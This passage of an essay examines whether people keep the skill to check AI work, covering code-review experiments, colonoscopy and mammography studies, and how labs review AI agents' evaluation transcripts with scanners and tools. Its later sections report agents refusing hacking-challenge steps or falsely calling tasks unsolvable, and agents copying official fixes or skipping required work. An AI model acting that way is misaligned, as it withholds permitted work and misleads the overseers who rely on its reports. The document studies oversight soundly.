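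Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, recorded with special glasses, did not reliably indicate a good check. Across all participants, eyes settled on fewer points per minute when people fixed the defect (147 against 167), but among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, the rate was higher on the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure either.

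Participants were nearly as confident after failures as after successes, but they rated their checking as more thorough when they fixed the defect (4.14 versus 3.49 out of 5). Of the 16 people with one success and one failure, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the success. A manager might therefore learn something by asking a reviewer whether she checked a case more carefully than usual, but little by asking whether she is sure. Comparing different reviewers' thoroughness ratings would be less informative, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests.

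The agent wrote the code for every participant, so this experiment does not show whether they would have found more errors if they had written the code themselves. Programmers may also introduce errors that an agent would avoid.

### Learning a library with and without AI

If knowledge of programming helps people catch an agent's errors, it matters whether they still gain that knowledge when they work with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None of the participants had used it before. Both groups had instructions and web search, and the assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write the complete solution on request. Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as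 fast as they could. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, on what code did and on finding errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. With 26 people in each group, the results are compatible with a true gap from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, so spending less time on the task probably explains little of the gap in scores.

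Shen and Tamkin think dealing with errors explains more. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the ones most relevant to checking an agent's work, and smallest on questions about reading code. This breakdown was not part of the planned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

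Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
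| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. The groups are also tiny, and the best score comes from only two people.

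People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in. This fits the finding by McCurdy and colleagues that effort alone does not explain the generation effect. It also suggests that making reviewers copy or retype an AI's findings would teach them little.

In other trials, the effect of AI also depended on how people used it, but the overall results differed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had been given access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used it to explain concepts gained most. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard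 deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In these trials too, participants chose how to use the AI.

### Remembering the code and performing without help

One experiment comes close to testing the generation effect with code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote programs with AI and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 4% of those who had worked without AI could not recall any line, compared with 41% of those who had used it.

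The gap is large, but some of it may come from time spent with the code, because the students without AI worked almost twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes against 5.9). Remembering a line of code is also different from noticing that it is wrong.

Good results with AI can hide poor learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who ask for help may be weaker at the puzzles anyway, so this gap does not show that the help harmed them. But people's scores with AI overestimated how well they could do without it afterwards.

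Checking that people work without AI can be difficult. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, roughly a quarter to a third of participants used AI when the rules forbade it. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that people followed the rules. A company that tests its reviewers without AI may need similar precautions.

### Attention in one session and learning over time

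The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues mainly concerns how people used skills they already had. A programmer who accepted the faulty billing function may have been able to think of testing a refund, and many participants did better in the second round of the same session. Shen and Tamkin measured what people had learned, but their participants did not have to find a hidden error in an agent's finished work. Their quiz also came minutes after the task, so it does not show how much either group would remember months later.

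If people who learn with AI understand less, and people who understand less miss more defects, then learning with AI could make people worse at checking code later. This is plausible because experienced programmers were more successful, but none of these studies tested both steps together. Researchers could do so by having people learn a library with or without AI, then asking all of them to check an agent's code that uses it.

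Even that would provide little evidence about deskilling. Trio was new to everyone in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, so the AI group failed to gain knowledge rather than losing it, which is closer to never-skilling. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees did say that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI, but this is one person's impression. To measure how much an established skill decays, researchers would have to compare the same people's unaided performance before and after months of working with AI, as some have tried to do with doctors.

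## Colonoscopy and mammography after AI was introduced

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether endoscopists who had worked with such a system found fewer adenomas when it was off.

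Four centres in Poland installed an AI system in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off by date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give staff time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

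| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI assistance were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

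Other outcomes did not clearly change. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071). Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy in both periods, and found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas were so rare that their detection could have fallen or risen by almost half, so that result is only slightly reassuring.

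### Fewer adenomas found or fewer to find

Nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas, so the detection rate combines two quantities:

detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one

If 45% of patients in each period had an adenoma, endoscopists found one in 63% of those patients before AI was introduced and in 50% afterwards, which would be a serious decline. But the detection rate would have fallen just as much if endoscopists had still found adenomas in 63% of the patients who had them, and the share of such patients had dropped from 45% to 35.5%.

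The patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower detection, and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the odds ratio, but the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. A comparison with centres that had not installed AI could have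 tested some of these explanations, but the study included no such centres.

Detection with the AI on was also lower than it had been before the AI was introduced. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about a fifth, from 36.7% to 44.7%. A similar relative gain on the original Polish rate of 28.4% would have given about 34%, well above the observed 25.3%. Either this system helped little in these centres, or something also lowered detection when it was on. That could have been a change in patients, or deskilling if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill.

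Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare AI with unaided work by the same doctors will exaggerate its benefit. The doctors' unaided work in those trials would be worse than it was before AI arrived.

The fall also varied greatly between centres:

| Centre | Detection before AI | Unaided detection after |
|---|---|---|
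| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The rate fell most at the two centres where it started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the other centres had less room to decline, but acknowledge that the pattern could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without Centre 3, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance, although excluding the centre with the biggest fall is bound to make the result look weaker.

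### Workload, effort and skill

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the extra work may have left doctors rushed or tired. Their total workload may have risen less than the number of colonoscopies, because much of the increase filled time previously spent on screening. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether doctors were rushing because they had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long endoscopists spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera out.

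Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain their result similarly, supposing that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In support, the team cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths, but the experiment does not show that this habit persists once AI is off.

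An endoscopist who has become less careful might recover as soon as someone shows her the figures, but one who has lost the skill would need practice. The Polish study cannot distinguish these cases, because its data cover only a period when endoscopists were alternating between working with AI and without it.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When AI can spot growths, endoscopists may practise spotting them less and focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. However, Budzyń and colleagues did not measure those other tasks, so there is no evidence that the endoscopists got better at anything else. In their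 reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.)

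| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six endoscopists with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. Among the experienced endoscopists, three did worse than before and three did better. The group's odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

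This does not refute the Polish result, because the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce unaided detection while doctors still use it on other patients, and that this effect may fade once the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also did not count polyps under 5 mm, so they would have missed a loss like the Polish one if it mainly involved very small adenomas. That explanation would fit the stable number of advanced adenomas.

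The results for the less experienced endoscopists are harder to interpret because they were still learning during the study. The average gap between the first and last phases was well over a year, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped beginners while they were using it. None of this shows how well beginners would do without AI after training, which the review calls the priority question for research. That question concerns whether they fail to acquire the skill in the first place (never-skilling) rather than lose it later (deskilling).

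In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after their hospital introduced AI, and found that unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that skills may improve over such a long period anyway. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that endoscopists found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would resemble the effect of a narrow question on the students who missed the gorilla. But the study was observational, and invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so I am cautious about attributing so large a difference to distraction.

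These results support deskilling less strongly than some coverage implies. A month after the Norwegian results appeared, Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reported evidence that deskilling was starting to happen in medicine and other fields. For colonoscopy, one study is worrying but has several plausible alternative explanations, and two later studies found no lasting decline.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

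The evidence from mammography (breast X-rays) is much more favourable to AI. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms needed a second reader. Software randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after staff had taken her mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one.

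The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the mammogram without the marks before turning them on.

The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

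| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman with 44% fewer readings. Women were assigned to groups at random, so a difference in patients is a much less likely explanation than in the Polish study. About 1.5% of healthy women were recalled in both groups, so radiologists did not find more cancers simply by recalling more people. In signal detection theory, this means d′ for the whole procedure rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

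The radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to recall women whose mammograms it ranked in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer, a medical news site, reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did.

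Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. The next screening may have caught some of the extra cancers, and others may never have caused harm. Both count as successes in the 80.5% figure. Earlier detection can still help patients, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, but the figures do not show that 76 cancers would have been missed permanently without AI.

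Results from Germany and Denmark agree with the Swedish trial. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a study of 463,094 women, German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell. Unlike the Swedish trial, neither study was randomised, so differences between patients may have affected the results.

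### Joint and unaided performance

The Swedish trial measured joint performance, meaning how well radiologists and AI detect cancer together. The main Polish result concerns unaided performance, meaning how well people detect adenomas without AI after they have worked with it. The two can move in opposite directions. If a reader and an AI system miss things independently, and the reader accepts every correct flag, then

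joint detection = 1 − (1 − reader's detection) × (1 − AI's detection)

Suppose that the AI detects 70% of anticipated anomalies and none of the unanticipated ones, and that the reader's own detection rate falls from 60% to 40% after a year of working with it:

| | Reader alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated anomalies, first year | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Anticipated anomalies, second year | 40% | 70% | 82% |
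| Unanticipated anomalies, first year | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Unanticipated anomalies, second year | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Someone who checked only anticipated anomalies would see joint detection by the reader and the AI fall by six points but remain far above what the reader could ever achieve alone. That person would not learn that the reader had lost a third of her unaided ability until the AI broke down or an anomaly appeared that it was not designed to detect.

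For a patient, the joint performance of doctor and AI usually matters most, but the doctor's unaided performance matters when the AI fails or the disease is one it can't detect. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals track detection with and without AI separately and have doctors regularly work without it, much as pilots and reactor operators practise for failures.

MASAI provides a rough test of unaided performance, although it wasn't designed to. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. If working with AI had made them much worse at reading without it, the control group's detection rate should have fallen below the programme's usual rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. Lång and colleagues reported a rate of 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 40,024 women in that group. Subtracting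 their figures from the trial's final figures gives a rate of about 4.6 among the 12,848 women who joined later, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is some evidence against a large decline over the 20 months of the trial. It also suggests that a weakened control group, the problem Budzyń and colleagues raised about colonoscopy trials, does not explain much of AI's advantage here. But it is a weak test, because two radiologists read each control mammogram and one could have caught what the other missed. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow over time.

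The tasks also differ in ways that could make unaided detection more likely to decline in colonoscopy. A radiologist reads a completed image, but an endoscopist has to create her own view by moving the camera, rinsing the bowel and looking behind folds. If she puts in less effort, some adenomas never appear on her screen, so a lapse can lower P(shown) as well as P(noticed | shown). The radiologists also had to look at each mammogram before displaying the AI's marks, whereas the Polish endoscopists saw the marks as they searched.

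### What the AI left in front of the reader

Endoscopists watched the live video, and at least one radiologist read each mammogram in the Swedish trial, where AI triage removed only some second readings. Both cases differ from that of the reviewer who reads only fifty AI-written paragraphs drawn from ten thousand transcripts. In an arrangement equivalent to the Swedish trial, at least one person would read each transcript, and an AI system would choose which ones a second person should also read.

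This matters because the scores were good but imperfect. In the analysis by Lång and colleagues, the mammograms that scored 10 made up 7% of the AI group's mammograms and contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in that group. Radiologists found the other 36 among mammograms with lower scores, including six among the 30,464 that scored 7 or less. If they had read only the mammograms that scored 10, they would have missed all 36, or 15% of the cancers found. Finding the six cancers in the lowest-scoring mammograms took a lot of reading, about 5,000 mammograms per cancer, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are this rare.

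Both AI systems also had a target specified in advance, so we can learn little from the trial's main results about unanticipated anomalies. Hernström and colleagues excluded from the analysis five women whom radiologists had recalled and doctors then diagnosed with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, because the trial was about breast cancer. Four were among the 10 women excluded from the control group of 52,882, and one was among the 9 excluded from the AI group of 53,052. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time, so it is not evidence that AI made radiologists less observant. These five are the only cases in the trial's published figures in which radiologists noticed a cancer that the screening was not meant to find, and five cases among 105,934 women are too few to show whether AI makes any difference.

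## Reading the transcripts of AI agents in safety evaluations

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. In their own research, the leading AI laboratories have moved away from having a person check everything. AI agents produce more work than people can read, so other AI systems do part of the checking.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. At Anthropic, the AI model Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the codebase, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own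 AI Successor*.

Some AI company staff say they have largely stopped reading the work themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, said there was no choice but to have a second copy of the Astra model read what the first had produced, although people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

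These are three people's impressions, and other evidence suggests that people remain closely involved. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model, and they intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so this figure is also AI-compiled evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, it found that AI was speeding up progress mainly by helping researchers, not yet by working autonomously. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can intervene because a result looks wrong without understanding the code behind it.

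Bodkin and colleagues also measured how people review code in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 54% for code with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted code ended 64% below the early-2024 level. But regular contributors typically submitted almost three times as much code, so the total number of comments may not have fallen. Reviewers may be spreading the same attention over more code, or the code may need fewer comments. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, so a manager who tracked only whether a review took place would have seen no difference.

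All these figures concern research and programming in general, not the share of safety-evaluation transcripts that people read. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits of researchers' understanding, found no leading laboratory that publishes measures of that understanding. However, people who review transcripts face similar pressure to rely on AI. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that people cannot realistically monitor the newest models' activity without using more AI.

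### Where people read and where scanners do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a procedure for this work in April 2026 with partners including METR and its American counterpart. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, divide the work between people and software roughly as follows:

| Step | What people do | What software does |
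|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Choose a broad question and learn how the test works | Nothing |
| 2. Prepare the database | Decide which runs to exclude | Collects and filters transcripts |
| 3. Explore the transcripts | Read a sample and take notes | Counts errors, searches for phrases and answers questions about the transcripts |
| 4. Refine the question | Choose specific signals to look for | Nothing |
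| 5. Develop a scanner | Write a rubric and correct the scanner's mistakes | Scans small batches |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Label a sample of transcripts | Compares the scanner's labels with theirs |
| 7. Use the results | Interpret the results and decide what to do | Scans the whole collection and flags transcripts |

Most of these steps use Inspect Scout, a free tool that can run scanners over thousands of transcripts at once. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

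People read raw transcripts mainly when exploring and validating. Exploration offers the best chance of finding an unanticipated anomaly, because nobody has yet decided what to look for. Dubois and colleagues call it essential but warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip it. They suggest reading some transcripts chosen at random and others that look odd, such as when an agent succeeds suspiciously quickly or fails an easy task after solving harder ones. Readers can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some, but they would miss anomalies in the middle.

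Data preparation can also remove an anomaly before anyone starts reading. In their example, Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs while preparing the database. This is sensible when comparing scores, but if an agent did something strange that crashed its run, the reviewer would not see it.

Scanners can also help with exploration. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving a scanner an "other" category for cases outside the rubric and having it explain each use. This broadens the scanner's question and may reduce the kind of omission that Shin found when models had to report on a lung nodule.

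### How reading uncovered the refusals

Dubois and colleagues illustrated the procedure with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The agents' scores were unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The scores therefore probably understated what the agents could do.

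They first tried to count the refusals with a simple scanner that searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it found a few. But when they read the transcripts, they saw that agents refused in many ways, sometimes without using any of those words. Anyone who had relied on the keyword count would have underestimated how often agents refused.

They then wrote a rubric for a language model with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. In early trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so they clarified its instructions. A researcher labelled transcripts by hand to check it. On 400 samples, the scanner scored 0.998 for detecting refusals, where 1 is perfect, and chose the right category 99% of the time, which amounts to about four mistakes. (The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner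 but gives these scores for Claude Sonnet 4.)

The definition was still incomplete. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the computer environment was broken, and they expanded "indirect refusal" to include this. A near-perfect score had not revealed the gap, presumably because the researcher and the scanner applied the same definition. This resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed.

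In the example, people found an anomaly by reading transcripts, then used a scanner to count how often it occurred. However, they knew where to look because the scores were low. If the agents had refused only the challenges they would have failed anyway, the scores would have looked normal and the researchers might not have investigated.

Refusals can also be common enough for almost any reader to find. Mohl and colleagues describe an audit of 6,390 transcripts by the UK institute in which one model submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks. Someone who read ten of that model's transcripts at random would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one refusal, but only a 2% chance of seeing an anomaly that occurred in one transcript out of 500.

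AI tools have uncovered problems that the designers of a test missed. Docent, from the research group Transluce, lets people ask a language model about a collection of transcripts. Mohl and colleagues report that researchers who used it on 21,730 agent runs found a bug that had leaked test data to one agent. Dubois and colleagues cite another problem that Docent's developers described, in a test of whether agents would carry out harmful requests. Error messages showed the agent a folder called "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. AI help can therefore lead people to anomalies they didn't anticipate, at least when they can ask their own questions.

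### How well scanners match human graders

Refusals are a fairly easy target because they are usually clear from the transcript. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues built to find flaws in tests had a harder job, and did much worse:

| Flaw in the test | Scanner model | Flawed transcripts caught | Flags that graders confirmed | Agreement on severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get the answer without doing the task | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% | 0.40 |
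| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% | 0.74 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% | 0.49 |
| Answer easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 62% | 0.75 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% | 0.33 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% | 0.15 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa for grades from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects the results). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for more than small ones.

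For every real case it caught, Claude's scanner for broken tools missed about five and raised about seven false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the shares in the third and fourth columns, was 0.14, and its agreement with the graders could have been due to chance. Mohl and colleagues suggest that failed commands are common in agents' transcripts, and that deciding whether one reveals a flaw requires knowing what the test's designers intended. Unlike the scanner, the graders could look up the test's design.

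GPT-5.4 and Claude had the same instructions for detecting broken tools but flagged largely different transcripts, with agreement of only 0.18. In another test, GPT-5.4 mistook an ordinary conversation between an agent and a simulated customer for a leak of information, while Claude did not. Using both scanners can therefore help. For access to answers, counting a flag from either one raised the share of problem transcripts caught to 75%, though it also wrongly flagged 20% of the sound transcripts.

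Despite these errors, the scanners found real flaws, including some that Mohl and colleagues think people reading at random would probably have missed. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug opened the official fix from the project's history in the 69th message, then copied it, including the explanatory comment. In another, an agent had to run three programs and read two labels from the resulting graph. It ran none of the programs and took the labels from the plotting code.

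People then judged which flags were right, and the graders sometimes reasonably disagreed. Mohl and colleagues think a well-tuned scanner might even outperform people at finding flaws in a particular test. The human grades are therefore an imperfect standard, and the scanners may have been right in some cases that were graded as mistakes.

### A run too long to read

A single transcript can now be too long for anyone to read, which adds to the problem of how many there are. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) examines a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 researched a machine learning problem and wrote a paper about it. The lead agent started sub-agents 79 times to carry out delegated tasks. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (words or parts of words), 89% of them from sub-agents.

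If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading everything would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. Reading only the lead agent's part would take about 70 hours and leave out 89% of the text. These figures are rough because people read code and prose at different speeds, but reading every such run in full would be impractical at any plausible speed.

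Transect, which the UK institute released in October 2026, instead produces a report that a reviewer can explore. The report shows recorded events, token use, sub-agents and AI-generated labels for the agent's activities on one timeline, and links each event or label to its source in the transcript. A reviewer can, for example, check whether the agent changed its behaviour after one of the eight points where software condensed its earlier history. Transect lets a team apply the same analysis to many runs, while Docent is better suited to open-ended questions.

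The links let a reviewer check a suspicious label in minutes without reading the rest of the run, so she can correct false alarms quickly if she follows the links. When Melumad and Yun offered people links to a chatbot's sources, only about one in four clicked on any.

Links are less useful for finding what the report omits. In the example, Pilditch and colleagues found that the agent spent its effort mainly on practical work and on writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. Because there is no link to something that is missing, a reviewer who wanted to confirm this would have to read the parts with other labels to see whether they contained any hypotheses.

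The labels may also hide an anomaly. One of Transect's scanners divides the run into phases using a predefined list of activities. This makes runs easier to compare, but an activity that nobody anticipated may be filed under the nearest heading. Another scanner classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, and Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from what the sub-agents did. If a sub-agent was told to check references but invented some instead, it could still be labelled "checking references". Since sub-agents wrote most of the text in this run, a reviewer would need to open some of their transcripts even when the labels looked normal.

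Pilditch and colleagues warn that tools of this kind could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". An analyst has to choose a model, a rubric and the size of the passages to label, and different reasonable choices can lead to different findings. Transect therefore records these choices and can collect labels from several models. Agreement between models shows only that their labels are consistent. Checking whether the labels are correct usually requires comparing them with an expert's judgement.

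Even a full transcript may omit important reasoning, because it contains only what the model wrote down. Reviewers often rely on this written reasoning to understand why a model acted, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design.

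### Errors that AI systems share

Asking several AI systems to check the evidence helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. It assumes that the agents are not trying to deceive anyone and focuses on questions that lack a clear test of the right answer and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as how far a result from an artificial test applies to a model in real use.

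Developers train models partly on human approval, which tends to remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

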